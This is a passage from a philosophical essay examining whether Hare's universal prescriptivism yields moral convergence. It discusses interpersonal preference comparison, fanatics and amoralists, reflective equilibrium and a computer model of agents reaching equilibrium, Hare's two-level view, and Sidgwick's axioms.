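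Rawls was criticising a particular argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial spectator imagines having everyone's desires and then satisfies as many of them as possible. Elstein replies that Hare derived his conclusion from universalizability and conditional reflection, and did not assume that many people can be treated as one. He adds that a bad argument for utilitarianism doesn't show that utilitarianism is false. Both points are fair, but in step 6 the lecturer treats his students' preferences exactly as he would treat conflicting preferences of his own. Hare can only justify this by saying that the students' preferences have become the lecturer's own, which depends entirely on step 4. Coetzee denies that they have, and attributes the mistake to Hare's attempt to treat conflicts between people like conflicts within one person.

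John Taurek raised a related objection in 1977. On his view, satisfying Mary's preference is good for Mary and satisfying John's is good for John, but no impersonal good increases when both are satisfied. Elstein accepts this and says that Hare doesn't need impersonal good. The lecturer recognises that John's wish gives him one reason to drive and Mary's gives him another, and then weighs these reasons against his own. This avoids one mistake that Taurek attributed to utilitarians. Taurek could still say that nobody loses 5 if the lecturer cycles, since John loses 3 and Mary loses 2. To treat their losses as worse than the lecturer's loss of 4, one has to add them together, and Taurek denied that different people's losses add up.

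Rawls also used a veil of ignorance, but he denied that the people behind it should assume an equal chance of being anyone. Harsanyi criticised him for this in 1975. Elstein sides with Harsanyi and thinks the obvious way to set up Rawls's veil leads to utilitarianism. On Elstein's account, Rawls avoided this result only by adjusting the veil to fit moral judgments he already held. One can also ask whether Harsanyi chose his own setup to fit his moral judgments, because giving every position an equal chance is a choice too, and it counts everyone's preferences equally.

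### Measuring preferences on one scale

All these calculations assume that a preference of 4 in the lecturer is stronger than a preference of 3 in John. Rabinowicz grants this for the sake of argument, as Hare more or less did, but he calls it highly contentious. The verdict can depend on this assumption. If the lecturer's preference is really 1.5 times as strong as his number indicates, his +4 should be +6, which makes the total +1, and he may cycle.

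A single person's choices show which of her preferences are stronger. If Mary gives up lunch to see the lecturer, she wants to see him more than she wants lunch. But nobody can choose between satisfying Mary's preference as Mary and satisfying John's as John. Harsanyi tried to solve this problem by having an observer rank outcomes together with the people who live through them. The observer might compare being John, kept waiting, with being the lecturer, stuck in his car, by imagining that she has each person's attributes. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* calls this method problematic because it relies on empathy. The method would not help Hare in any case, because his lecturer must take on John's preference at the same strength, and he can't do that unless there is already a fact about how strong it is compared with his own.

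Elstein accepts that preferences can be compared directly only within one person. He thinks it makes no sense to say that one person's preferences are stronger overall than another's, just as it makes no sense to say that someone gives everything a higher priority. He therefore gives each person the same total amount of preference, divided among the things that person wants. If cycling takes up a larger share of the lecturer's total than punctuality does of John's, the lecturer's preference is stronger.

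Maximizing the total satisfaction of preferences can, surprisingly, leave someone with nothing. Suppose Cass, Derek and Emily each have 30 units of preference to spread over 15 red objects and 15 blue ones. Cass likes all the objects equally, so each is worth 1 to her. Derek wants only the red ones and Emily only the blue ones, so each red object is worth 2 to Derek and each blue one is worth 2 to Emily. Giving Derek everything red and Emily everything blue produces the largest total, 60, but leaves Cass with nothing.

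Elstein thinks this fails to count Cass equally. He would give Derek ten red objects, Emily ten blue ones, and Cass five of each, even though the total would then be only 50. He borrows the idea from Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources in an auction where everyone starts with the same number of clamshells. If Cass, Derek and Emily each had 30 shells and every object cost three, they could buy the shares Elstein recommends.

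Elstein regards the equal totals as an ethical commitment, not a discovery about preferences, and admits that he has not worked out in detail how to fit them into Hare's argument. If Elstein is right, the lecturer has to decide what counting people equally means before he can write down +4, −3 and −2. The lecturer may then find, as with Cass, that counting them equally does not mean adding up their preferences and choosing the highest total.

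## The fanatic and the amoralist

Even if the lecturer could settle his numbers, two kinds of people could reason without contradiction and still not arrive at the morality Hare expected. A fanatic makes moral judgments but holds to an ideal even when he imagines being its victim. An amoralist reasons well but makes no moral judgments. Hare admitted in 1963 that he could not refute the fanatic, but later came to think he could. He never claimed that the amoralist makes a logical mistake.

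### The Nazi who would die for his principle

In *Toleration and Fanaticism*, a chapter of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare has a liberal argue against a fanatical fascist to show how far moral reasoning can go. The fascist is a Nazi who thinks that all Jews ought to be killed. By universalizability, his principle would apply to him if he were Jewish. To make him take this case seriously, Hare suggests showing him convincing evidence that his and his wife's real parents were Jews, then asking whether he still thinks his family should go to a concentration camp. After he answers, the questioner admits forging the evidence and asks what he now thinks about killing Jews.

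Hare expected most Nazis to give way at this point. But a Nazi could say, "Then send us to the camp." He applies his principle to everyone, he has faced what it would mean for him, and he accepts the imperative that follows from it. Hare conceded that he had no further logical argument against such a man, though he thought very few people were like him.

Norton (1977), in *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?*, traces this concession to Hare's sharp division between interests and ideals. Under this division, universalizability guides the answer to "What ought I to do?" when people's interests conflict. But when an ideal is at stake, a person ought to do whatever accords with it, so anybody can become a fanatic without breaking a rule of logic.

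Fanatics in this sense need not be wicked. Imagine a scholar who thinks a dying language ought to survive, although its last speakers would rather raise their children in a more useful one. If he would make them keep it, and would say the same if he were one of the children, he puts an ideal above people's interests just as the Nazi does. An argument that refutes the Nazi on purely logical grounds should also refute the scholar.

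We can fail to refute someone without granting that his view is as good as any other. Elstein quotes Simon Blackburn's reply to people who think that non-cognitivists must grant this. Blackburn says that the Taliban's view on educating women is wrong mainly because it is inhumane, cruel and arbitrary, and that the absence of moral facts would not make this all right. This seems correct, but it does not bring the two sides any closer to agreement. Andy Egan pointed out in 2007 that two people may hold conflicting moral views so firmly that neither would count any change in his own view as an improvement. Neither would then have a reason, by his own standards, to change his view, though each could still call the other wrong.

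### Ideals as preferences

Hare gave the first full version of his answer to the fanatic in 1972 and developed it in *Moral Thinking*. It relies on conditional reflection, in which the Nazi imagines being a Jew who badly wants to live. If he fully knows how strong that wish is, he now wishes equally strongly to live in that case. Say this wish has a strength of 100, and his ideal that all Jews should die has a strength of 30. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Hare regarded an ideal as a universal preference. It differs from a personal preference in content, but its moral weight still depends on how many people hold such preferences and how strongly.

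The Nazi therefore has to weigh 30 against 100. If he still tells people to kill him in that case, he gives too little weight to his own interests, which is imprudent. If he lets his 30 override the 100 of an actual victim, he puts his own preference above a stronger one, which Hare considered a kind of egoism. So on Hare's account, the fanatic reasons badly. An annotated bibliography in the encyclopedia entry *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* objects that Hare "invents a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic".

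Even someone who accepts conditional reflection can question the next step, where the Nazi's ideal becomes one preference weighed with the rest. Hare wanted critical thinking, which works out what is right from logic and facts, to take no moral views for granted. Lebon, in *Hare and Moral Thinking*, explains that even the moral relevance of satisfying preferences was supposed to result from the method rather than be assumed by it. The Nazi must therefore set aside his view that Jews ought to die and count it only as a wish with a strength of 30. Hare would treat the liberal's ideals the same way, so the procedure looks neutral.

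Counting ideals only as things people want would not look neutral to an abolitionist living among slave-owners. She thinks that slavery would be wrong even if she and everybody else stopped minding it. If a neighbour told her that her conviction mattered because it was something she wanted, and mattered more when she felt it strongly, she would say that he had misunderstood her. Her reason for following her ideal is not that it is hers, so the charge of egoism does not apply to her or, for the same reason, to the Nazi. Treating ideals this way assumes a large part of preference utilitarianism.

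Hare can answer that there are no moral facts for an ideal to be true to, so an ideal can hardly be anything other than a strong preference about how everyone should live. This is a fair reply from a non-cognitivist, but it describes only the state of mind of a person with an ideal, who still has to decide how much weight to give it. Lebon complains that Hare leaves "preference" ambiguous between a disposition to act and a considered judgment of what is valuable. The ambiguity matters because it affects what makes a preference strong. If people show the strength of their preferences by what they would choose, a Nazi who would really go to the camp shows that his ideal is stronger than his wish to live. If strength is intensity of feeling, logic does not require people to prescribe whatever they feel most intensely. A recovering alcoholic may crave a drink more than anything else and still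 consistently tell his friends not to give him one.

Hare's son John, also a philosopher, found a further difficulty, summarised in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, 4.3.3, “Ideals”*. Wanting to think as nearly as possible like one of Hare's archangels is itself an ideal. If ideals count only as preferences, this one has to be weighed too, and many people may not care much about it. If Hare instead holds to it whatever others prefer, he treats it much as the fanatic treats his own ideal.

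Now suppose the Nazi's ideal has a strength of 300. It then outweighs his victim's wish to live, and a preference utilitarian has to agree with him. Hare accepted this, but he thought nobody in the real world has an ideal that strong. Such a Nazi would be no exception to convergence, because he and the utilitarian would reach the same verdict. Hare advised people to rely in practice on simple principles suited to the world they live in, such as a firm rule against killing, and not to revise them to fit fantastic cases.

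This is less reassuring once many people share the ideal. A million townspeople might each want to see a heretic burned with a strength of 1, while the heretic wants to live with a strength of 100,000. Nobody in the town is unusually fanatical, yet together they outweigh him by ten to one. Hare could say that most of them would stop wanting this if they thought more clearly and knew more. That may be true, but it depends on the townspeople's psychology. It also seems the wrong sort of reason for sparing the heretic, since he would have no defence if they thought carefully and still wanted him burned.

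### Someone who never says "ought"

Lebon notes that an amoralist can stay out of Hare's argument either by avoiding moral words or by using them only to deny that anyone ought to do anything, as B could. He can still want things, make plans and give orders, but he cannot complain in moral terms. If C has him locked up, he can shout "Don't!", but he can't say that C ought not to do it.

Hare could not give the amoralist a moral reason to start making moral judgments, because only someone who already made them would be moved by it. He therefore appealed to prudence in chapter 11 of *Moral Thinking*. But as Lebon points out, a selfish person does best if everyone else is moral and he is not, less well if everyone is moral, including him, and worst if nobody is. So unless others follow his example, he seems to have no selfish reason to be moral.

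Hare agreed that an "arch-demon" who knew everything and could do anything would act morally only when that served its interests. But human beings cannot work out whether every act serves their interests, and they would often be wrong if they tried. They mostly act from settled dispositions, so the practical question is which dispositions it is best to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare replaced Aristotle's question about what sort of person to be with the question of what sort of people he should bring up his children to be.

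Hare asks us to imagine bringing up a child with only the child's own good in mind, and claims that we would teach him the same moral principles that critical thinking recommends. Crime doesn't generally pay, and people who don't love others tend to live less happily among them. Hare also doubts that anyone could become disposed to follow moral principles only as far as needed to keep other people's approval.

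Lebon accepts part of this. We would probably teach the child to obey the law, avoid doing what most people condemn, and be loyal to his friends. A journalist who prints what a politician told her in confidence gets one good story, but she won't be told any more secrets, so even a selfish person has reason to keep some agreements. But we would not teach the child to risk his life for a stranger. People are often kind to members of their own country or community and harsh to outsiders, and a child who grew up that way might do very well. Lebon admits that these are empirical guesses, as Hare's claims are too.

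Utilitarianism is also an especially demanding morality to teach him. It may require him to give up any amount of his own happiness if others gain more, and sometimes to do things that most people condemn. Hare replied that only people with a "vocation" for saintly deeds need attempt them, because if moral standards were too high, too many people would give up on morality. Lebon thinks this may be true of people who must accept a moral code whole or not at all. But he thinks it doesn't excuse someone who can work out for himself that he ought to give away half his income, because that person could equally claim to have no vocation for telling the truth.

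Hare has a better reply, which Lebon also describes. He needs to show only that the child will do better by being moral than by being an amoralist, since logic is supposed to rule out moralities other than utilitarianism. But this reply relies on the earlier argument from "ought" to utilitarianism, which has gaps. If the child grows up believing that everyone ought to put their own people first, he has a consistent morality that is not impartial. And if he has decent habits but never asks what he ought to do, he gets most of the benefits that Hare describes while remaining an amoralist.

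### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd in Lydia, usually called Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible when he turns it. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help, and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that nobody with such a ring would stay just, because people are just only when they cannot safely be unjust.

Most of Hare's prudential argument does not apply to Gyges, because nobody can catch him or retaliate. If he still has a reason to be just, it must come from something the ring doesn't change, such as affection for the people he would hurt. Plato thought that injustice damages the unjust person's soul even when nobody finds out. If that is true, invisibility would not protect Gyges from the damage, but Hare does not rely on such a claim. His argument depends on people being easy to hurt, needing each other's goodwill, and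 being bad at judging when they can get away with something.

These facts about human beings give most parents good reason to bring up honest children, but they are an odd basis for a claim about capable reasoning. If morality is prudent mainly because people reason badly, someone who reasons better may have less prudential reason to be moral. A person who gets better at predicting what others will do, or at concealing what he has done, needs their goodwill less and makes fewer serious mistakes. His abilities come a little closer to those of the arch-demon, for whom Hare admitted that the argument fails.

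### Choosing a different word

People could also avoid Hare's conclusion by giving up the word "ought", even if he is right that anyone who uses it must in the end accept utilitarianism. Elstein calls this the "shmoralising" objection, where shmoralising is a practice much like making moral judgments except that it doesn't require universalizability. For example, the people of a valley might say that they "shmought" to keep their promises and help their neighbours. They praise those who do and blame those who don't, but their rules refer to the valley by name and do not apply to anyone outside it. Hare can show that "shmought" doesn't mean "ought", but the people of the valley can accept this and keep following their rules.

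Hare had used a similar argument himself. Lebon explains that when opponents tried to derive evaluations from facts using words like "courageous", Hare told people who did not want to commend a man to drop the word and say only that he faced danger willingly. Lebon says "chaste" and "chivalrous" became rarer partly because people no longer wanted to express the approval they carried. It seems people could drop "ought" in the same way. Elstein adds that Hare risks turning the most basic questions about how to live into questions about what words mean, a fault Hare found in his opponents.

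Blackburn had raised this problem with Hare after reading a draft of *Moral Thinking*. Hare answered that the chapter on prudence explains why people should keep asking moral questions. Elstein doubts this is enough. The chapter compares being moral with having no morality at all, whereas shmoralisers keep much of what makes morality useful. The villagers can still trust and help one another, so they may live as happily as Hare's well-brought-up child. Hare could also say that moral philosophers ask "What ought I to do?" and must therefore study the word "ought". But the villagers want to know why they should ask that question rather than another.

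### Commitments that come with acting

Elstein thinks Hare needs help from Kant at this point. People who give up a word are still agents, since even deciding to do nothing is a decision. If acting for reasons already commits people to universalizability, they can't escape it by changing their vocabulary. Elstein's argument roughly follows the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard.

1. A person who stops to think about what to do has to treat something as a reason for doing it.
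2. She can ask why it is a reason. If she answers by mentioning a desire, she can ask why that desire gives her a reason, and so on without end.
3. Only a principle that she cannot reject while still acting for reasons would put an end to these questions.
4. A principle like this cannot depend on any particular aim, since she could reject the aim. It can require only that she act on principles she could will as laws for everyone.

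Philosophers call this a transcendental argument, because it starts from something people cannot avoid doing and works back to what must be true if they do it. Late in life, Hare accepted that in the last part of the *Groundwork* Kant had gone beyond analysing morality, and that there was "more to be done" than analysis. Elstein suggests Hare may have seen that his own theory needed something similar.

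David Enoch replied to arguments of this kind in 2006 by asking why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something very like acting but without an agent's commitments. Kantians can answer that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, as agents do. This is a good answer, and it shows that giving up agency is much harder than no longer calling oneself an agent.

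The last step is less convincing. If thirst is a reason for one person to drink, it is presumably a reason for anyone else who is thirsty, so every reason may be general to some extent. But Gyges can accept this, as the universal egoist could. He can agree that anyone else with such a ring would have just as good a reason to take the throne from him, without wanting them to do it or telling them to. A coherent Caligula, who wanted above all to make people suffer, could say something similar. To get Hare's "ought" from agency, a Kantian has to show not only that reasons are general, but that in acting for a reason Gyges also *prescribes* that others act on it, even when he is their victim.

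Without that further step, Hare's argument supports convergence at most among people who moralize, and only if they also accept that they must weigh their ideals as preferences. Many people do moralize, since most claim to be doing what is right, as Lebon says on Hare's behalf. But nobody has to moralize all the time. Lebon gives the example of self-employed people who understate their earnings when they are unlikely to be found out and their neighbours don't disapprove. If such a man asks what he morally ought to do, Hare would tell him to pay. If he asks what would be prudent, the answer may well be to keep the money, and Hare cannot say that the second question is less rational than the first. The man can argue sincerely about justice at other times and still ask only the prudential question about his taxes.

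## Coherence, intuitions and whether one morality is left

Even if everyone asked what they morally ought to do, and kept asking until each person's moral views were consistent, they might still disagree with one another. One woman may think that a promise to a dying friend binds her even if keeping it does nobody any good, while her sister thinks that such promises lapse when the friend dies. If both apply their views without exception, neither contradicts herself, so nobody can change either woman's mind by pointing out a contradiction. Whether consistency leads to one morality therefore depends on how many consistent moralities there are, and on whether people who remove their contradictions tend to end up with the same one.

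### One person's balance and everyone's

Most moral philosophers deal with contradictions by a method that Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts with her judgments about cases, looks for principles that would account for them, and then revises the judgments or the principles until they agree, a state called reflective equilibrium. For example, she may believe that people should always share things equally, and then notice that she wouldn't split a supply of insulin between her diabetic son and his healthy sister. She can change her principle to say that people should share according to need, or, if she finds the original principle compelling enough, keep it and give up her judgment about the insulin.

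Rawls wanted people to start from "considered" judgments, which they make when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of his method, which only tidies up these first judgments, from the wide version that Rawls preferred. In the wide version, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics. Ideally she would consider every relevant argument, though nobody could do that. She may change her mind completely, as someone might after reading Marx or Nietzsche.

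Rawls accepted that even one person might not have a unique reflective equilibrium, since the result could depend on where she began and how her thinking proceeded. In 1974 he called the method "a kind of psychology" that did not presuppose objective moral truths.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that different people cannot reach the same stable view unless each reaches a stable view, but that this does not guarantee agreement. People who begin with different judgments may follow the method of reflective equilibrium perfectly and still settle on different views. Kelly and McGrath noted that one might well count this against the method, because a good way of investigating a subject should bring careful inquirers closer together over time. They also imagined someone who starts with the considered judgment that people ought to kill at random. The method as usually described does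 not exclude this judgment, so they proposed that people should start only from judgments they are justified in holding.

Scanlon defends reflective equilibrium against the charge that it makes justification relative to each person. When two people reach different equilibria, he suggests, each should go back to the point where their reasoning diverged and ask who made the better choice there. If neither can fault the other's choice, both views may be equally justified. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but accepting it means giving up the idea that careful reflection leaves only one morality.

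### Ten agents and 128 principles

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a computer model to find out when a group of people using this method would agree. They represented a case as a string of yes or no answers to questions about its features. Their own example concerns whether someone knows she has a diamond in her pocket, but a moral example works the same way. Suppose the question is when a person may break a promise, and that four features matter:

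1. Did someone pressure her into making it?
2. Will breaking it prevent serious harm?
3. Does she give warning?
4. Does she make up for the loss?

If the answers are yes, yes, yes and no, the case is YYYN.

A principle in the model consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the number of features in which another case can differ from the central one and still be covered. A principle centred on YYYN with a tolerance of one allows her to break the promise in that case and in the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

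The simulations used five features, which gives 32 possible cases. Leaving aside the trivial principles that accept every case or none, a principle can have a tolerance of one, two, three or four features, which gives 4 × 32 = 128 principles. Each sorts all 32 cases consistently, and an agent who accepts the cases that one of them covers and rejects the rest is in reflective equilibrium. If all 128 were equally likely, two agents would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the same one.

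Each agent considered the cases one at a time. Some cases came with an intuition to accept or reject them. If a case had no intuition, or the intuition agreed with the agent's principle, the agent filed the case. If the intuition and the principle clashed, the agent could move the centre of its principle, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or postpone the case and drop the intuition later. Some agents moved the centre at least 90% of the time, others changed the tolerance that often, and a third group chose among the four options at random. No agent could make a change that reversed its verdict on a filed case. These rules guaranteed that every agent would reach an equilibrium, so Baumgaertner and Lassiter could count how many different equilibria a community of ten agents reached.

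When the agents started with different principles, they ended with close to ten separate views on average, although the paper doesn't show the data for this result. Agents who started with the same principle converged more, but the more intuitions they had, the more they diverged.

This happens because someone may have to change their principle to fit an intuition, and different changes may fit it equally well. To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose Ann and Ben both start with the principle centred on YYYN. Both feel that it is fine to break a promise in the case NYYY, where nobody applied pressure but the person will make up for the loss. Their principle doesn't cover this case, which differs from the central one in two features. Each makes the smallest possible change, Ann by moving her centre to NYYN and Ben by moving his to YYYY. They now agree about NYYY but disagree about NNYN,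 where someone breaks a promise she freely made, for no good purpose and without compensation, but gives warning. Ann's new principle permits this and Ben's does not. If neither has an intuition about NNYN, each judges it by their new principle, and that verdict then limits how they can change the principle later.

Agents who mostly changed their tolerance ended up closest together, partly because an agent that never moves its centre has only four non-trivial principles to choose from. But some became so strict that they accepted no cases, not even their own central one. It helped a little if the agents agreed about which features mattered most and changed the less important ones first.

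Baumgaertner and Lassiter then gave the agents the same starting principle, habits of deliberation, ranking of features, number of intuitions and order of cases. Under these conditions, agents who mainly used one strategy did well at reaching one view or a few, and agents who chose at random did worst. Baumgaertner and Lassiter doubt that real people would ever have so much in common.

They also tested whether agents would agree more if their intuitions followed a pattern, in which agents could have an intuition to accept a case only if it had a certain feature, and to reject it only if it lacked that feature. The pattern made agreement more likely when agents had few intuitions, but it made no noticeable difference once they had intuitions about more than a tenth of the cases (about three in 32). In most of the remaining disagreements, the agents were not close to agreeing.

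### Agents who never talk or look back

The agents in this model never talk to one another. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who shared their principles and verdicts would agree more quickly and more often. They mention judges, who have to follow earlier decisions, and teachers who tell a class which verdict on a thought experiment most philosophers accept. Sharing of this kind would probably produce agreement, but the agreement wouldn't always be good evidence for the shared view. If thirty students accept a verdict because their teacher announced it, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the teacher's opinion.

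The agents also have only one principle each, with no arguments or background theories, and they cannot reopen a case. Real people have several principles, as well as arguments and theories, and can reopen cases. If Ann noticed that her new principle let people break promises for no reason, she would probably change it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter say that their simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach, so we should not expect real people to do better than their agents. This is convincing about whether each agent reaches equilibrium, because the ban on reopening cases helps guarantee that. It is less convincing about whether agents agree with each other, since the ban also makes their early choices permanent. Baumgaertner and Lassiter recognise this trade-off.

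*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a different model, in which an agent can see all the relevant sentences from the start and can revise its earlier commitments. The agent looks for a systematic theory that accounts well for its commitments, then adjusts the commitments to fit the theory without straying too far from its initial ones. It repeats this until nothing changes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against comparing this model directly with theirs, because the two represent different versions of reflective equilibrium and theirs was designed to study agreement among several agents.

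In most of the runs, the computer assigned intuitions at random, so the agents had nothing to discover. If most real people's intuitions respond to something they share, such as a dislike of suffering, people might agree far more than these agents did. The runs with a single key feature test this possibility only roughly. Still, Ann and Ben began with the same principle and the same intuition about the case before them, and neither made a mistake, so different starting points, which Kelly and McGrath emphasised, are not the only reason careful people might disagree.

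### Hare's rejection of intuitions

Hare would have told Ann and Ben not to consult their intuitions when deciding which principle was correct. In *Essays on Bioethics* (1999), he wrote that the intuitions many moral philosophers treat as the final authority come from their upbringing. He thought it futile to appeal to them when discussing abortion, because the question is "not of what our intuitions are, but of what they ought to be". If a bishop's daughter and a surgeon's son feel differently about abortion, and each finds principles to match those feelings, each will have a more orderly version of what their parents taught them.

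Brandt made a similar objection in 1979. He said that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's confidence in a moral belief shows how credible it is. Coherence alone doesn't make beliefs credible either, since a novelist can make every detail of a story fit together.

Hare needed a starting point other than moral intuition. According to *Moral Thinking*, a review of his book in the London Review of Books, he thought that the logic of moral concepts entirely determines the rules of critical thinking, and that philosophers discover this logic by studying how people ordinarily use words. In *The Structure of Ethics and Morals* (1989), he distinguished formal questions from substantive ones. Whether there is anything wrong with beating people for fun is a substantive question, since others can disagree with someone who says there isn't and give reasons. But someone who says there is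 nothing morally wrong with doing what we ought not to do hasn't understood the words, so that question is formal. Hare wanted to settle the formal questions first, without relying on any opinion about the substantive ones.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept much of this criticism. A person who becomes convinced that her feelings about abortion only reflect her upbringing can give them up as part of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that this makes the method nearly empty, since it can absorb any criticism. Scanlon replies that the method still forbids excluding a whole class of considered judgments in advance, or treating one class as already justified on some other basis. Hare did both, excluding moral intuitions and giving a special status to judgments about the meaning of moral words.

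### Accepting a principle and observing it

Hare still had to explain why moral intuitions feel so authoritative and why people should usually follow them. He divided moral thinking into a critical level, at which his archangels would reason, and an intuitive level, at which people follow simple principles they have learned, often through feelings such as guilt and indignation. Hare called people thinking at the intuitive level "proles", but he meant that each person should learn to alternate between the two roles. *Richard M Hare*, an article on utilitarianism.net, traces the idea to *Freedom and Reason*, though Hare developed it fully only in *Moral Thinking*.

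Critical thinking is supposed to tell people which simple principles to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this using two kinds of utility. A principle's observance utility is the good that comes from people following it. Its acceptance utility is, roughly, the good that comes from people *trying* to follow it, including the good or harm they do when they get it wrong.

The difference can be large. Suppose people face a hundred occasions when they are tempted to lie. In five of them a lie would do 10 units of good, and in the rest it would do 5 units of harm. A principle that permits lying only when it does good has an observance utility of 50. But people who accept this principle might also talk themselves into twenty harmful lies, doing 100 units of harm, so its acceptance utility would be −50. A ban on all lying would have a utility of 0 if they kept to it. These people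 would therefore do better with the ban, although an archangel would do best with the first principle.

The encyclopedia gives a similar example about adultery. A principle that permits it when a marriage is already breaking up may have a higher observance utility than a complete ban. But its acceptance utility may be lower if there are seducers who readily persuade themselves that other people's marriages are over. Hare generally expected simple, fairly general principles to have higher acceptance utility than detailed ones, because people are ignorant and deceive themselves.

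Acceptance utility depends on what people are like and how they live. People in a country with honest courts may do well to teach their children never to take private revenge. Where there are no courts, a family known never to retaliate might have its cattle stolen every winter. Even if all critical thinkers agreed, they could rightly teach different everyday principles in these two places. So differences in how people feel about revenge aren't necessarily evidence against Hare's kind of convergence.

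### The sheriff and the innocent man

In a well-known objection to utilitarianism, an American sheriff faces a mob that is about to lynch several people. He can prevent this by executing one suspect, who is innocent. A utilitarian apparently has to tell him to do it if this would have the best results. Critics say that executing an innocent man is clearly wrong, and conclude that utilitarianism is false.

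Hare answered that this conviction belongs to the intuitive level. Someone thinking critically would probably recommend bringing up sheriffs so that they could never consider judicial murder. A sheriff who was willing to consider it might misjudge the mob, or convince himself too easily that a man he disliked had to die. Since someone thinking critically would approve of the sheriff's revulsion, Hare thought the revulsion could not count against critical thinking.

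This explains well how sheriffs should be trained, but the critics were asking whether the execution would be right in the case they described, in which it works and does no further harm. An archangel who knew this would have to say yes. Hare can reply that such cases hardly ever occur and that intuitions have not developed to deal with them. But someone who understands this may still think the execution would be wrong, and Hare gives her judgment no weight.

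No intuition about a case can therefore count as evidence against Hare's theory. If critical thinking recommends having the intuition, he calls it useful, and if not, he blames a bad upbringing. This needn't be a fault. A surveyor who has measured a wall can ignore how long it looks because he trusts his tape. Hare likewise needs independent grounds for trusting his account of critical thinking.

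### Two levels in one mind

Williams objected in 1988 that one mind cannot combine the two levels in the way Hare wanted. He argued that moral dispositions are more than a mechanism for producing the best result in confusing conditions. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that they "constitute a way of seeing the situation". The sheriff sees the prisoner as a man he must not betray. From an archangel's point of view, only the satisfaction of preferences matters, and the sheriff's horror is just a means to it. Williams thought the sheriff could not see the situation in both ways. Mackie had raised a similar objection in 1985.

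The encyclopedia adds that a rule of thumb is "a paper shield against temptation". Suppose the sheriff knows that the only reason for his principle is that refusing usually has better results. If he becomes convinced that tonight is an exception, he has no reason to refuse. He would be safer from temptation if he could forget the theory whenever he had to act, but Hare expected people to understand both levels.

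Hare had anticipated the objection in *Moral Thinking*. He pointed out that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the overall aim of victory, and principles he learned in training, such as concentrating his forces. He thought that if a soldier can do this under fire, a moral agent can presumably do something similar.

The comparison works for rules of thumb. A commander concentrates his forces because this usually helps him win. If he sees that dividing them would win a particular battle, he divides them. But Hare had come to dislike the phrase "rules of thumb" for moral principles. He thought that people should feel compunction when they break such a principle, even if they were right to break it and had no cause for remorse. The commander has no reason to feel compunction about dividing his forces. Hare suggested that "ought" changes its meaning at the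 intuitive level so that other considerations can override it. But the sheriff is convinced that he must not execute the man, whatever the other considerations are.

Williams was probably too strict in saying that nobody can combine the two points of view. A judge may exclude proof of a defendant's guilt because the police found it in an illegal search. She can know that he is guilty and also see that excluding such evidence discourages illegal searches. But she doesn't think it would be monstrous to convict him, and if parliament changed the rule, she could follow the new one right away. If the sheriff came to regard his horror of judicial murder as she regards the rule of evidence, he would have lost most of that horror. Even if he did his critical thinking at one time and acted on his feelings at another, he would still remember what he had concluded about them.

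Hare's defence of ordinary intuitions, like his argument that it is prudent to be moral, depends on human weakness. The better the sheriff could predict what the mob would do, the less reason Hare could give him to keep his principle when breaking it would save more people.

### What the premises have to supply

Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model suggests that an agent with no intuitions would keep the principle it started with and use it to sort every case, because no intuition could clash with it. Ten such agents who started with different principles would still hold ten different principles at the end, and any agreement among agents who started with the same one would be trivial. Removing intuitions therefore eliminates one source of divergence but gives agents no reason to converge.

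Hare's thinkers can therefore agree only if they start from the same rules. If the meaning of "ought" supplied these rules, as Hare believed, they could avoid the kind of disagreement Ann and Ben had. This would be an advantage over reflective equilibrium, whose defenders don't promise that everyone will reach the same result.

But the rules would also have to settle how much weight to give each person's preferences, and the lecturer who gives double weight to the wishes of whoever has to travel shows that they may not. It is also doubtful that ordinary usage supports all the rules. Hare admitted that it is much odder to say "I must" and then not act than to say "I ought" and then not act. He said that "ought" aspires to the status of "must", and that in rigorous moral thinking people have to use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that he seems to waver between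 describing the language and tightening it. If usage is the evidence, it includes the man who says he ought to visit his aunt and then stays at home. Hare may have good reasons to prefer the stricter use, but they can't come simply from observing how people speak.

Philosophers also test Hare's premises against examples. They accept conditional reflection because of cases like the packed sandwiches, then revise it because of cases like the sadist. This closely resembles reflective equilibrium, applied to the concepts of preference and knowledge instead of to right and wrong.

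Hare could say that these are judgments about language, not morals. This is clearly true of the claim that there is nothing wrong with doing what we ought not to do, which any competent speaker would reject. It is much less clear for the principle of conditional reflection. Competent speakers disagree about it, and they can all be consistent, because one can keep the general principle and another can add an exception for cruel desires. Hare gives moral intuitions no weight, so he cannot appeal to them to settle the disagreement.

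## Impartiality as a self-evident truth

Philosophers who trust at least some moral intuitions can also argue for impartiality by saying that anyone who thinks clearly about it will simply see that one person's good matters as much as another's. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published in 1874), Sidgwick claimed to see this as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic or geometry. On his view, a creditor who cares less about his debtor's dread of prison than about his own has missed a truth, though he need not have misused the word "ought" or contradicted himself.

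### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick counted a moral principle that felt obvious as self-evident only if it was clear, survived careful reflection, was consistent with other such principles, and won the agreement of other competent judges. He rejected "I ought to keep my promises" because, on reflection, he found that it needed further justification, but three principles met all four conditions.

1. *Justice.* It cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong for B to treat A, merely because they are two different people.
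2. *Prudence.* The mere fact that one moment comes later than another is no reason to care less about it.
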